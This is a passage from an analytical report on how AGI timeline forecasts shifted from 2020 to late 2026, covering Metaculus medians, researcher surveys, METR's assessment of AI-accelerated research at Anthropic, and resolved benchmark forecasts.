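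Waymo's service also has limits that matter for the larger promises. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after three of its cars entered a construction zone, and Waymo suspended freeway trips everywhere, according to Sega's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026). Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) reports that nearly half the miles Waymo drives in California carry no passenger. Empty miles make it harder for autonomous taxis to undercut the cost of owning a car, which Zimmer expected to happen by 2025.

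### How far the case applies to AGI

The ratios in the last table are weak grounds for multiplying the time horizon of every AGI forecast by 1.3 to 2. The claims concern one technology in one country and were late for the same reasons, so together they amount to little more than one case. Two of the three finished rows are company promises, while the Metaculus median for AGI combines the forecasts of people who mostly have nothing to sell.

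Self-driving cars offer forecasters much better data than AGI does. Researchers could count cities, rides, miles and crashes years before the service became common. A forecaster who was wrong about 2017 could learn from that before forecasting 2021. Benchmark scores give AGI forecasters some feedback, but Christiano's main lesson from driving is that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is larger than benchmarks suggest. Quiggin underestimated that gap after the desert trials, and an AGI forecaster who relies on test scores could do the same.

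The gap may be smaller for some AI work. A programmer can test and correct code before anyone uses it, whereas a driver has to handle rare emergencies correctly the first time. Christiano therefore thinks it would be a mistake to expect the need for reliability to delay automated programming as much as it delayed driving. He also points out that people may find driving easy only because humans evolved to see and react quickly, so it may not be easier for AI than engineering or science. Permits, vehicles and local testing slow the spread of robotaxis from city to city, and software needs much less of all three.

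Founders in both fields can raise money by naming early dates, but the fields differ in what the people doing the technical work think. The self-driving engineers Christiano knew thought his forecast was much too optimistic. In 2023 he gave a 30% chance that by July 2033 AI would have as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert, and the AGI researchers he most respected thought that was too low. If his account is right, the usual remedy for hype, asking engineers instead of executives, would have led to later dates for self-driving cars and earlier ones for AGI. But his choice of whom to respect may have skewed the sample, and researchers who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it.

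The target is also less clear for AGI than for self-driving cars. Self-driving cars had six official levels, photographs of empty driver's seats and a public list of cities, yet Brooks and Waymo's admirers still disagree about whether the cars are driverless. On Metaculus, level 4 became available in October 2020, six months before level 3, so progress didn't follow the order of the scale. AGI has no agreed scale, and its definitions range from passing four tests to outperforming leading professionals in most occupations. Two people could therefore watch the same system appear and disagree by a decade about how early or late the forecasts had been.

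## How AGI forecasts shortened from 2020 to early 2025

Two Metaculus questions provide the most detailed record of AGI forecasts in this period. The easier one opened in January 2020 and asks when a "weakly general AI" will become publicly known. According to *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), a single system must pass a Turing test, score at least 600 on the mathematics part of the SAT (an American college entrance exam), do well on a set of language puzzles, and play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Transpolitica's *Measuring AGI* adds that the system must train on fewer than ten SAT exams and learn the game in less than 100 hours of play. The harder question opened on 23 August 2020 and asks for a "general AI". This system must also withstand two hours of questioning by judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, and assemble a model car from instructions.

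The medians in the table come from people who happened to write them down. Several are from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, which compares the medians when it was written with those from "about a year ago". The article appeared no later than 18 July 2023, when the Lifeboat Foundation (2023) reposted it. Its year-old figures must date from before June 2022, because the median for the easier question had already dropped to 2028 by then. Two more medians come from *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023), written ten days after OpenAI released GPT-4.

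| Forecast made | Weakly general AI | General AI | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2050 | About 2070 | The Decoder; *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* |
| February 2021 | 2036 | | *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* |
| Spring 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| June 2022 | October 2028 | | Transpolitica |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| 24 March 2023 | About mid-2025 | About 2033 | Leong |
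| By July 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| Around the end of 2024 | December 2026 | 2031 | Metaculus; 80,000 Hours |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 | Metaculus |

Forecast dates moved later in 2021 before they fell. On the easier question, the median was about 2032 in August 2020 and as late as 2047 in October 2021. On the harder question, a plot in Leong's post shows dates moving later throughout 2021 and then dropping steeply. No obvious disappointment explains the rise. One commenter on the plot thought that AI research in 2021 had gone about as well as believers in ever-larger models expected. The passage of a year can explain a delay of about one year, but not ten or fifteen.

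The five annual revisions did not all go in the same direction. If they had, that would have been mild evidence of a mistake. The rise in 2021 also makes the fall in 2022 less impressive. The forecast for the easier question moved 14 years earlier in spring 2022, but nearly half of that shift only returned it to where it had been in February 2021.

The median forecast for general AI hardly moved from mid-2023 to the end of 2024. An undated copy of the Metaculus page, older than the February 2025 copy, shows 29 November 2031, about a month later than the date in The Decoder.

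### Researchers and smaller groups

Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys estimate when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The fourth survey collected answers in December 2024 but didn't come out until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.hu, gives the median dates from all four surveys. The table lists them with forecasts from smaller groups and the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

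| Who | When | What they forecast | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | 2016 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| AI Impacts survey | June–August 2022 | The same | 2059 |
| AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | The same | 2042 |
| Cotra | 2020 | AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution | 2050 |
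| Cotra | 2022 | The same | 2040 |
| Superforecasters in the persuasion tournament | October 2022 | One system passes four tests | 2060 |
| Experts in the persuasion tournament | October 2022 | The same | 2046 |
| Samotsvety | January 2023 | AI passes an adversarial Turing test | About 2042 |

Samotsvety is a group of forecasters with strong records on short-term questions. For AGI, Samotsvety (2023) required an AI to pass as human when judges compared it with someone in the top 5% who could consult experts. According to Hadshar, the group gave this a 31% chance by 2030 and 63% by 2050, and a straight line between the two reaches 50% in about 2042. Its 2022 forecasts had been considerably later. Samotsvety met to revise them less than two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, because Epoch AI had asked for new figures, so the timing reflects the request as well as the news.

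Researchers' forecast dates moved only two years earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 12 years earlier in the next 15 months or so. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a survey that Zhang and colleagues ran in 2019, fits the earlier period of little change, with a median of 2060. But they reworded the definition, and AI Impacts considers much of their data hard to compare with its own. Their survey had an advantage over those of AI Impacts because it asked some of the 2016 respondents the same questions about specific milestones again.

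The AI Impacts samples changed between surveys, which could have affected the forecast dates. The 2022 survey covered authors from two machine-learning conferences, while the 2024 survey covered six conferences and journals. For the latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because their employers now publish less in those venues. If those researchers expect AGI sooner than others, their underrepresentation would make the median later, so it can't explain why the median moved earlier.

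Answers to the surveys' second question, about automating every occupation, changed similarly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a median of 2116 from the 2023 survey, down from 2164 in 2022. In 2024 the median fell again, to 2098. The expected wait until every occupation is automated therefore fell by about 35% from 2022 to 2023 and by 20% from 2023 to 2024, compared with 35% and 25% for every task.

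### How much of the fall came in steps

The next table divides the Metaculus record into periods and names some of the releases in each.

| Period | Releases | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 to February 2021 | GPT-3 | 14 years earlier | Question opened in August 2020 |
| February 2021 to spring 2022 | Codex | 7 years later | Later |
| Spring to October 2022 | PaLM, DALL-E 2, Gato | 14 years earlier | 17 years earlier |
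| October 2022 to mid-2023 | ChatGPT, GPT-4 | 2–3 years earlier | 8–9 years earlier |
| Mid-2023 to end of 2024 | o1 | 1 year later | No clear change |
| December 2024 to February 2025 | o3 | No figure | About 1 year earlier |

The median forecast date for general AI fell by about 27 years between spring 2022 and February 2025, and 17 years of that drop came before ChatGPT was released. Releases in spring 2022 included Google's large language model PaLM, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, and DeepMind's Gato, which could chat, play games and control a robot arm. The reasoning models o1 and o3 affected the date much less than any earlier group of releases.

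However, measuring the changes in years exaggerates the early ones, because a shorter wait can shrink by fewer years. The median forecast put general AI about 35 years away in spring 2022, about 17 years away by the end of October, and a little over 8 years away by mid-2023. Each change roughly halved the expected wait, so in proportional terms ChatGPT and GPT-4 together mattered as much as the releases of spring 2022.

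GPT-3's effect on the forecasts is nearly impossible to measure. OpenAI released it before the harder question opened, and the easier question began with about 20 forecasters, so a few new forecasters could have moved its median by years.

On the easier question, all of the net shortening came in periods with a famous release. This is weak evidence that forecasts moved in steps, because some AI company releases something notable in almost any period of several months. People may also remember PaLM better than Codex, OpenAI's 2021 programming model, because forecasts moved after PaLM. Commenters on the plot in Leong's post disagreed about its shape. One saw a rising trend that turned sharply downward around December 2021, and wondered why the turn came before the releases that would explain it. Another saw one very steep update in early 2022 with a fairly flat line on either side, and thought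 the data were too noisy to date the change to a particular month.

### New forecasters or new opinions

Some of the sudden shift in forecasts in spring 2022 may have come from new forecasters. The number of forecasters on the easier question grew from 284 to 354 in a month that spring, and Transpolitica counted 497 in June. This means 43% of the June total had joined since the count was 284.

The newcomers alone could have lowered the median a lot without anyone changing their mind. Suppose all 213 of them expected weakly general AI by October 2028, and so did an eighth of the original 284 forecasters. Just over half the crowd would then have expected it by that date, even if every original forecaster had kept their old forecast. The extra weight on recent forecasts would strengthen the effect. This is an extreme case, since the newcomers surely didn't all agree, but it shows that the median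 could fall much more than the typical forecaster's opinion changed.

Cotra's forecast doesn't have this problem. Between 2020 and 2022, before ChatGPT came out, she moved her own date from 2050 to 2040 while keeping the same definition. Some of the shortening in those years was therefore a real change of mind, although one person's forecast can't show how much.

### Movement after each release

The months after June 2022 offer one test of whether Metaculus users underreacted. The median for the easier question had just fallen by 14 years, to October 2028, and OpenAI would not release ChatGPT until 30 November. If users were still catching up, the median should have kept falling, but it was still 2028 at the end of October. The evidence from the harder question is less clear. A team in the persuasion tournament put that question at 2042 after a fall of 15 years "in recent months", and by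 31 October it was 2040. The two-year fall could be slow adjustment, a response to further news, or ordinary variation.

The period after GPT-4 gives a longer test. Suppose a crowd closes 30% of the remaining gap each year, like the slow forecaster in Section 2, with the gap measured in proportions so that the date can't fall into the past. After a year in which its expected wait halved, it would cut the wait by a further 40% over the next year. The median forecast for general AI would then have reached about mid-2029 by mid-2024, but it was still 2031 in December 2024. Disappointing news could have hidden the catching up, but benchmark scores rose faster in 2024 than before.

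The dates also did not rebound, as they would have after a burst of hype. The median on the easier question moved from about mid-2025 in March 2023 to December 2026 at the end of 2024. The passage of time alone could explain this shift of roughly 18 months over 21 months. The question's conditions may also have pushed the date later, since a company can build a very capable model without testing it on Montezuma's Revenge under the required limits.

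Underreaction fits the researchers' forecasts better. AI Impacts surveyed researchers just after the releases of spring 2022, when Metaculus users had already moved their dates by more than a decade, and found almost no change since 2016. The researchers' median then moved 12 years earlier by October 2023 and another five by December 2024, while the Metaculus median for general AI did not change. These shrinking revisions fit slow adjustment, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 arrived between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and o1 between the last two, so researchers who adjusted at once to each release could have produced the same numbers. Adamczewski points out that the medians depend on how analysts fit curves to the answers and combine them, so the five-year shift is less certain than the 12-year one.

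These snapshots can rule out a lag of several years among Metaculus users, but not one of a few weeks. Monthly data could detect shorter lags, and Longterm Wiki's *AGI Timelines Dashboard* describes a website that offers the Metaculus series for download. The harder question has about 54 monthly revisions from August 2020 to February 2025, enough to detect a correlation of roughly 0.27 between one revision and the next. Any lag would probably come from the forecasters rather than from the way Metaculus calculates the median, because about √n new forecasts are enough to change the median substantially on a question with n forecasters. For the harder question, which had 1,499 forecasters in February 2025, that is fewer than 40.

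### Whether forecasters should have seen it coming

Some people predicted further shortening at the time. In autumn 2022, an article for the magazine Return (2022) forecast AGI by 2025 by "looking at Metaculus trends and squinting". The median for weakly general AI was then 2028, and the article extended its downward trend until the forecast date matched the current date. The median fell to about mid-2025 within six months but then moved later, and the question was still open at the end of 2025. The article also described the trend as consistently downward, although it had not been in 2021.

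Leong's post includes a more formal version for general AI. A straight line through the whole series falls by 5.5 years per year, so the forecast date would equal the current date on 9 October 2025. A line through only the forecasts from 2022 onwards falls by 16 years per year, and the two dates would be equal on 31 October 2023. Both days passed without the question resolving. Extending the gentler slope from the March 2023 median of about 2033 would have predicted a further fall of nearly ten years by December 2024, but the median fell by about two.

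Not everyone agreed in March 2023 that forecasts should keep shortening. A reader named titotal disagreed with Leong in a reply, predicting a bubble over the next couple of years and no AGI for at least ten.

In Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020), users also predicted what date leading forecasters would give for AGI on July 1, 2022. The question was open from July 2020 until 26 April 2022. The 81 people who answered gave a median of May 2035, with the middle half of their combined forecast running from May 2031 to October 2040. The leading forecasters' date turned out to be June 2030, about five years earlier than the crowd's median. If the crowd were well calibrated, a result at least this early would occur slightly less than a quarter of the time. Some of the 81 may have answered in 2020 and never updated their forecasts.

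Critics of the falling dates sometimes argue that people should have updated "all the way" when GPT-3 came out. In their view, those who used it in 2020 could see where language models were heading, so GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 should not have surprised them. One commenter on Leong's post replied that most people had no access. To them, the commenter said, news about AGI sounded as hyped as a cryptocurrency scam, and only direct use could show that GPT-4 worked while IBM's Watson, an earlier system promoted with grand promises, did not.

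This argument defends the general public well, but it is weaker for AI researchers, who could read the GPT-3 paper and judge its results for themselves. Even so, GPT-3 did not prove that larger models would keep improving so quickly, and anyone who fully updated in 2020 would have been betting that they would. An analyst could test the argument by comparing people who used GPT-3 in 2020 with similar people who didn't. If access was what mattered, the first group should have shortened their timelines earlier and changed them less in 2022 and 2023.

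For the easier question, we can make one comparison using the probability for a fixed year instead of the median date. In February 2021, Metaculus users gave weakly general AI about a 25% chance of arriving by 2029. Around the end of 2024, according to Metaculus, they gave it a 75% chance of arriving by October 2029. A rational forecaster who starts at 25% has at most a one-in-three chance of ever reaching 75%, so this rise is unremarkable. It would look more suspicious if measured from early 2022, when the median was later. If the probability was 15% then, the limit would be one in five. But choosing the most pessimistic moment in the record as the starting point makes almost any series look like a mistake.

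## The lengthening of AGI forecasts in 2025 and what followed

AGI forecasts moved later in 2025, but the size of the change depends on the starting date. According to 80,000 Hours, the Metaculus median for general AI moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 a year later, a delay of 28 months. But by 22 February 2025, the median had dropped to April 2030. The two starting figures can both be right, because forecasters were still reacting to o3, the reasoning model that OpenAI had announced in December 2024. Measured from the February low, the delay was 43 months over an 11-month period.

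The table shows the median for general AI, the harder of the two Metaculus questions.

| Date of forecast | Median date for general AI | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | 6.5 |
| 22 February 2025 | April 2030 | 5.1 |
| 9 August 2025 | July 2032 | 6.9 |
| 30 October 2025 | June 2033 | 7.6 |
| January 2026 | November 2033 | 7.8 |
| 26 July 2026 | October 2032 | 6.2 |
| Between mid-May and October 2026 | About November 2030 | 4.1–4.5 |

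The last two rows differ by about two years. Forecasters may have changed their minds that quickly, or one of the pages may be out of date, as a stored copy from autumn 2025 was. Either way, the median was earlier in mid-2026 than in January. Neither row reflects the news of November 2026.

The median had moved 27 years earlier between spring 2022 and February 2025, and the 43-month lengthening reversed only 13% of that shift. The reversal was larger in proportional terms. The expected wait shrank from 35 years to 5.1 and then grew to 7.8, which reversed 22% of the fall on a logarithmic scale. The passage of time alone could account for about 11 of the 43 months.

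New forecasters could also have contributed. The question gained 242 forecasters between February and August, according to Metaculus. If all of them had put general AI later than July 2032, they could have moved the median to about that date even if no one else had changed their forecast.

The median forecast for the easier question, Anthony's on weakly general AI, stayed about two years away. It was December 2026 at the end of 2024, October 2027 in late October 2025, and August 2028 in July 2026. A forecaster who learned nothing new and gave the event a 29% chance of happening each year, if it had not happened already, would produce the same sequence.

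### The reasons forecasters gave

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), also published on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes in detail how one forecaster's estimates changed. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI could do all AI research and development by the start of 2029, and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. In August, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5, he lowered these probabilities to 15% and 45%.

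Greenblatt had thought that AI might be able to complete eight-hour software tasks half the time by then, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own successful attempts. AI fell short of that because progress sped up less than he had allowed for. On METR's measure, the length of task AI could complete was doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024.

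He then extrapolated the trend, estimating that if task length doubled every 170 days, AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. Reaching that point by the start of 2028 would require doublings every 96 days, which he gave about a 25% chance. He thought AI would probably take more than another year to do all research engineering, and perhaps 3 to 18 months after that to do all AI research.

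His forecast moved less than the Metaculus median. He took ten percentage points from the years before 2029 and moved five to 2029 to 2032 and five to later years. This implies a median about a year later, if the yearly chance he gave for 2029 to 2032 continues into 2033.

A reader asked Greenblatt whether he was overreacting to one model, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. That concern hardly applies to Metaculus users. Their median forecast shifted by 38 months between February and October, and 27 months of that shift had occurred by 9 August, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5.

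Rob Wiblin gave a broader explanation in a January 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. AI companies had trained reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. People hoped the models would also get much better at messier tasks, such as booking a flight or organising an event, but this mostly didn't happen. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that this had made him expect AGI later, because it closed off one route to very rapid progress.

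Another reason was the computing power needed for further gains. Drawing on work by the philosopher Toby Ord, Wiblin said that more than two-thirds of the gains from reasoning models came from giving them longer to think. Companies could increase thinking time from nothing to a minute, but the world doesn't have enough chips to increase it to 100 minutes for everyday use. Ord also estimated that reinforcement learning might use computing power only a millionth as efficiently as the older method of training models to predict the next word.

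Wiblin qualified these arguments a month later. Epoch AI had replied to Ord that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of about five to ten each year. For example, OpenAI spent about $4,500 per question to pass the reasoning test ARC-AGI-1 in late 2024, and $11 per question to match that result a year later. Wiblin added that Ord's estimate of a millionth was based on little data. Several researchers also told him that reinforcement learning lets models complete tasks that older models could not, however long they reasoned.

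Some of the other reasons for longer forecasts were older. AI models don't improve on the job as new employees do, and AI research involves much more than programming. Discoveries also get harder to make as researchers use up the easy ones, so AI companies may need more and more help from AI just to keep the same pace. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario about AI rapidly improving itself, left this last point out of its first model. Including it moved the project's forecast dates one to two years later.

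### Bad news or fading enthusiasm

Reasoning models did not improve as much at messy tasks, and this was genuinely bad news. It also fits the difference between the two Metaculus questions. Forecasters became more cautious about a system that must work with physical objects and withstand long questioning, but not about one that mostly has to do well on tests and play an Atari game.

The AI Futures Project made its correction because it had found a gap in its own model, not because of bad news or fading enthusiasm. The arguments about learning on the job and the limits of programming are harder to classify. People had made them for years, and Wiblin says they became more prominent in late 2025. One would expect this if the mood changed first and people then looked for reasons.

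Benchmark results could justify only a little of the lengthening. In the earlier example of a forecaster choosing between two trends, slow growth in the ECI in the first half of 2025 would have moved her date about five months later, and faster growth in the second half would have moved it about ten months earlier. Metaculus users instead moved their median 16 months later between August 2025 and January 2026, and the passage of time explains at most six of those months.

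Benchmark scores don't show whether companies can afford to keep raising them, so someone who accepted Ord's argument could still have expected a slowdown while scores were rising on trend. But the best ECI score kept growing at close to 15 points a year in the first half of 2026, so the slowdown had not yet come.

If Greenblatt's shift of about a year is a fair guide to what the news warranted, and the passage of time explains another 11 months, about 20 of the 43 months remain unexplained. Fading enthusiasm and new forecasters could each explain some of them. The comparison is rough because Greenblatt forecast the automation of AI research, while the Metaculus forecasts were for general AI.

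Public excitement had also run ahead of what forecasters believed. Even AI 2027 forecast a superhuman programmer about a year and a half later than its scenario depicted. Some of the enthusiasm that faded in 2025 had therefore never been part of the forecasts.

### The shortening of 2026

The mood changed again within weeks of Wiblin's episode. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day in early February, and each company said its model had helped to develop itself. Many programmers reported that AI was transforming their work. Wiblin suggested that progress might not have sped up. Models may have just become good enough to be worth using at work, and people could mistake the sudden rise in use for a jump in ability.

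In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave earlier forecasts for the AI Futures Project's "automated coder", an AI system good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount.

They gave four reasons. METR had released a new version of its time-horizon measure, new models had continued the fast trend, and both forecasters had shortened their estimates of the doubling time, Kokotajlo's from 5.5 months to 4. Fourth, Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the task length he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

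The four-month doubling time was real evidence of faster progress, since it is shorter than the 170 days Greenblatt had expected in August. But Kokotajlo's new threshold depends partly on a judgement of how impressive a model is, so enthusiasm is more likely to influence it than to influence the measured trend.

Others were more cautious. By May, Todd had concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell. Anthropic's Mythos model might be a sign of acceleration, but it was only one model, and the gain might have come from an increase in computing power that the company couldn't sustain.

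### METR's report on Anthropic

The most important new evidence came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

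Their main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Employees who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That is compatible with progress only doubling, because faster workers still have to wait for experiments and share computing power. METR warned that such self-reports are hard to interpret.

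METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it had lasted so long. METR tentatively estimated that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

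The doubling depends heavily on the choice of data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR also lists reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration, which uncutnews.ch reproduces in German in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. One is that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the doubling would be Anthropic catching up with its rivals.

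This would help explain why the best ECI scores across all companies didn't show a similar acceleration in the first half of 2026. Another explanation is that the public index leaves out unreleased models, whereas METR's analysis included three that Anthropic had finished training between July and October.

METR also listed reasons why it might have underestimated the acceleration, such as signs that some growth rates had recently risen further. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's models from July might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although Anthropic had said in August that they had not.

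Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR's staff disagreed about some of the findings, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

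### The November forecasts

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if companies did not deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

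They calculated that METR's findings implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's 1.9 to the old pace of 1 gives a similar figure, 1.72. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of theirs.

They then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in several ways:

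| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's ability to choose good research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI increases their output | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Keep only the simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |

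These results are not fully independent, because all four rely on information about Anthropic and the last also assumes that METR's estimate is correct. If the 1.4-fold estimate that includes other companies' models is right, the same calculation gives a speed-up due to AI of only about 1.3.

The February 2027 date also relies on the very few original simulations that had such a large speed-up, which are at the extreme end of the results from a model that had just made a poor prediction. When Lifland and colleagues kept only simulations that also had a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moved later. They said they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, but doubted that any would change their main conclusions.

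Other people moved in the same direction. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year. She had not seen the unredacted report. She thanks Greenblatt for help with modelling and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments, so agreement among the four is much weaker evidence than four independent assessments would be.

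Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, made a smaller change later that month. According to Inc. Russia, which does not define AGI, he raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% after a series of AI-assisted results in mathematics and physics. A rational forecaster who starts at 50% has up to a 77% chance of reaching 65% at some point, so this revision is unremarkable.

### Overreaction, late correction or a large surprise

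In February 2026, Wiblin wrote that the swing from urgency to calm during 2025 had probably gone too far, and that the swing back was probably going too far as well. He took the new evidence seriously but expected the change in mood to be larger than the change in AI. He wrote this nine months before METR's report, so it is weak evidence about whether forecasters overreacted in November.

Newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who made a major revision after METR's report had probably made a mistake beforehand. But a large revision does not prove an earlier mistake, because a forecaster who correctly gives an event a 4% chance should still change her mind a lot if it happens.

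But Mowshowitz also gives evidence that people could have predicted the news. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Anyone who believed that figure should not have found METR's very surprising. The AI Futures Project had last published forecasts in August, so its November revision included a delayed response to September's news. However, forecasters had good reason to trust a company's estimate more after outsiders had examined its data.

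Mowshowitz thinks some people may be overreacting rather than catching up with the evidence. In a later post on his blog, thezvi, he worried that some were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

The large moves may also have been justified. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% probability to a model of AI progress in which a speed-up this large has a 4% chance, and a 20% probability to a rival model in which the chance is 40%. If she fully trusts METR's report, her probability for the rival model should rise to 71%. If she thinks METR had a 15% chance of reporting such a speed-up even if it had not happened, that probability should rise to only 40%.

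The main disagreement is therefore about how much to trust the report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who said the report "is missing too much". Cotra, who took the findings very seriously, also said the debate urgently needed more and better evidence. Because METR depends on AI companies for access, critics have questioned whether it can act as a check on Anthropic.

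### What a second reversal does to the case for hype

The shortening of forecasts in 2026 makes it less certain that forecasters had overshot in early 2025. That was reasonable to suspect in January 2026, because they had moved their dates much earlier and then much later, with more movement than the bad news seemed to justify. But if the evidence now supports a date around 2030, the February 2025 median of April 2030 was about right, and the later move to November 2033 was the larger error.

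The early date could still have been an overreaction to the evidence available in February 2025. Forecasters had not yet seen the models of 2026 or METR's report, so they might just have been lucky.

The changes of direction alone provide little evidence of repeated overreaction. Forecasts moved earlier until early 2025, later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, which makes two reversals in three moves. This would happen 25% of the time if each move were equally likely to go either way regardless of the last. It would happen about 35% of the time if forecasters overreacted to each piece of news by half, as in the diagnostic-expectations example. Someone who started with even odds between these two explanations would now put the probability of overreaction at 58%.

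The next changes in these forecasts could be more informative. If dates move later without new bad news, forecasters probably overreacted in November. If dates keep moving gradually earlier without new good news, slower forecasters are probably still catching up.

McCandlish has promised that Anthropic will publish its own analysis of the pace of progress. Forecasters could state in advance how far an estimate of 1.3 times or 2.5 times would move their dates. Lifland and colleagues assumed that AI companies would not deliberately slow down, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September. If a superhuman AI researcher has not arrived by the end of 2027, it may be hard to tell whether the forecast was wrong or the companies slowed down.

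## Forecasts of AI progress that have already resolved

Nobody can calculate the error in a predicted AGI date until AGI arrives, but people who forecast AGI often also forecast test scores, company revenue and other things that become known within a few years. In 2017 *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* pointed out that its respondents expected many milestones within a decade, so their near-term forecasts would eventually show how reliable the respondents were.

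Most of the forecasts scored since then were too low. This one-sided error is easy to mistake for underreaction, which concerns how forecasters revise their forecasts. Testing for underreaction requires at least two forecasts of the same thing.

### What forecasters expected in 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with a prize pool of $5,000 per question. Forecasters predicted the best AI score on four benchmarks for 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. For June 2022, they expected 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 57.1% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in many subjects (Steinhardt 2022, *AI Forecasting One Year In*). The actual scores were 50.3% and about 68%, both far out in the upper tails of the forecasts. AI also did somewhat better than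 expected on a video benchmark, but somewhat worse at recognising images altered to fool it.

Google's Minerva model raised the record on the MATH benchmark from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the question resolved. If Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high instead of too low.

The 2022 persuasion tournament ran until October, so its participants had time to learn about Minerva. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The table shows the probabilities that participants had given to four AI outcomes, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

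| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

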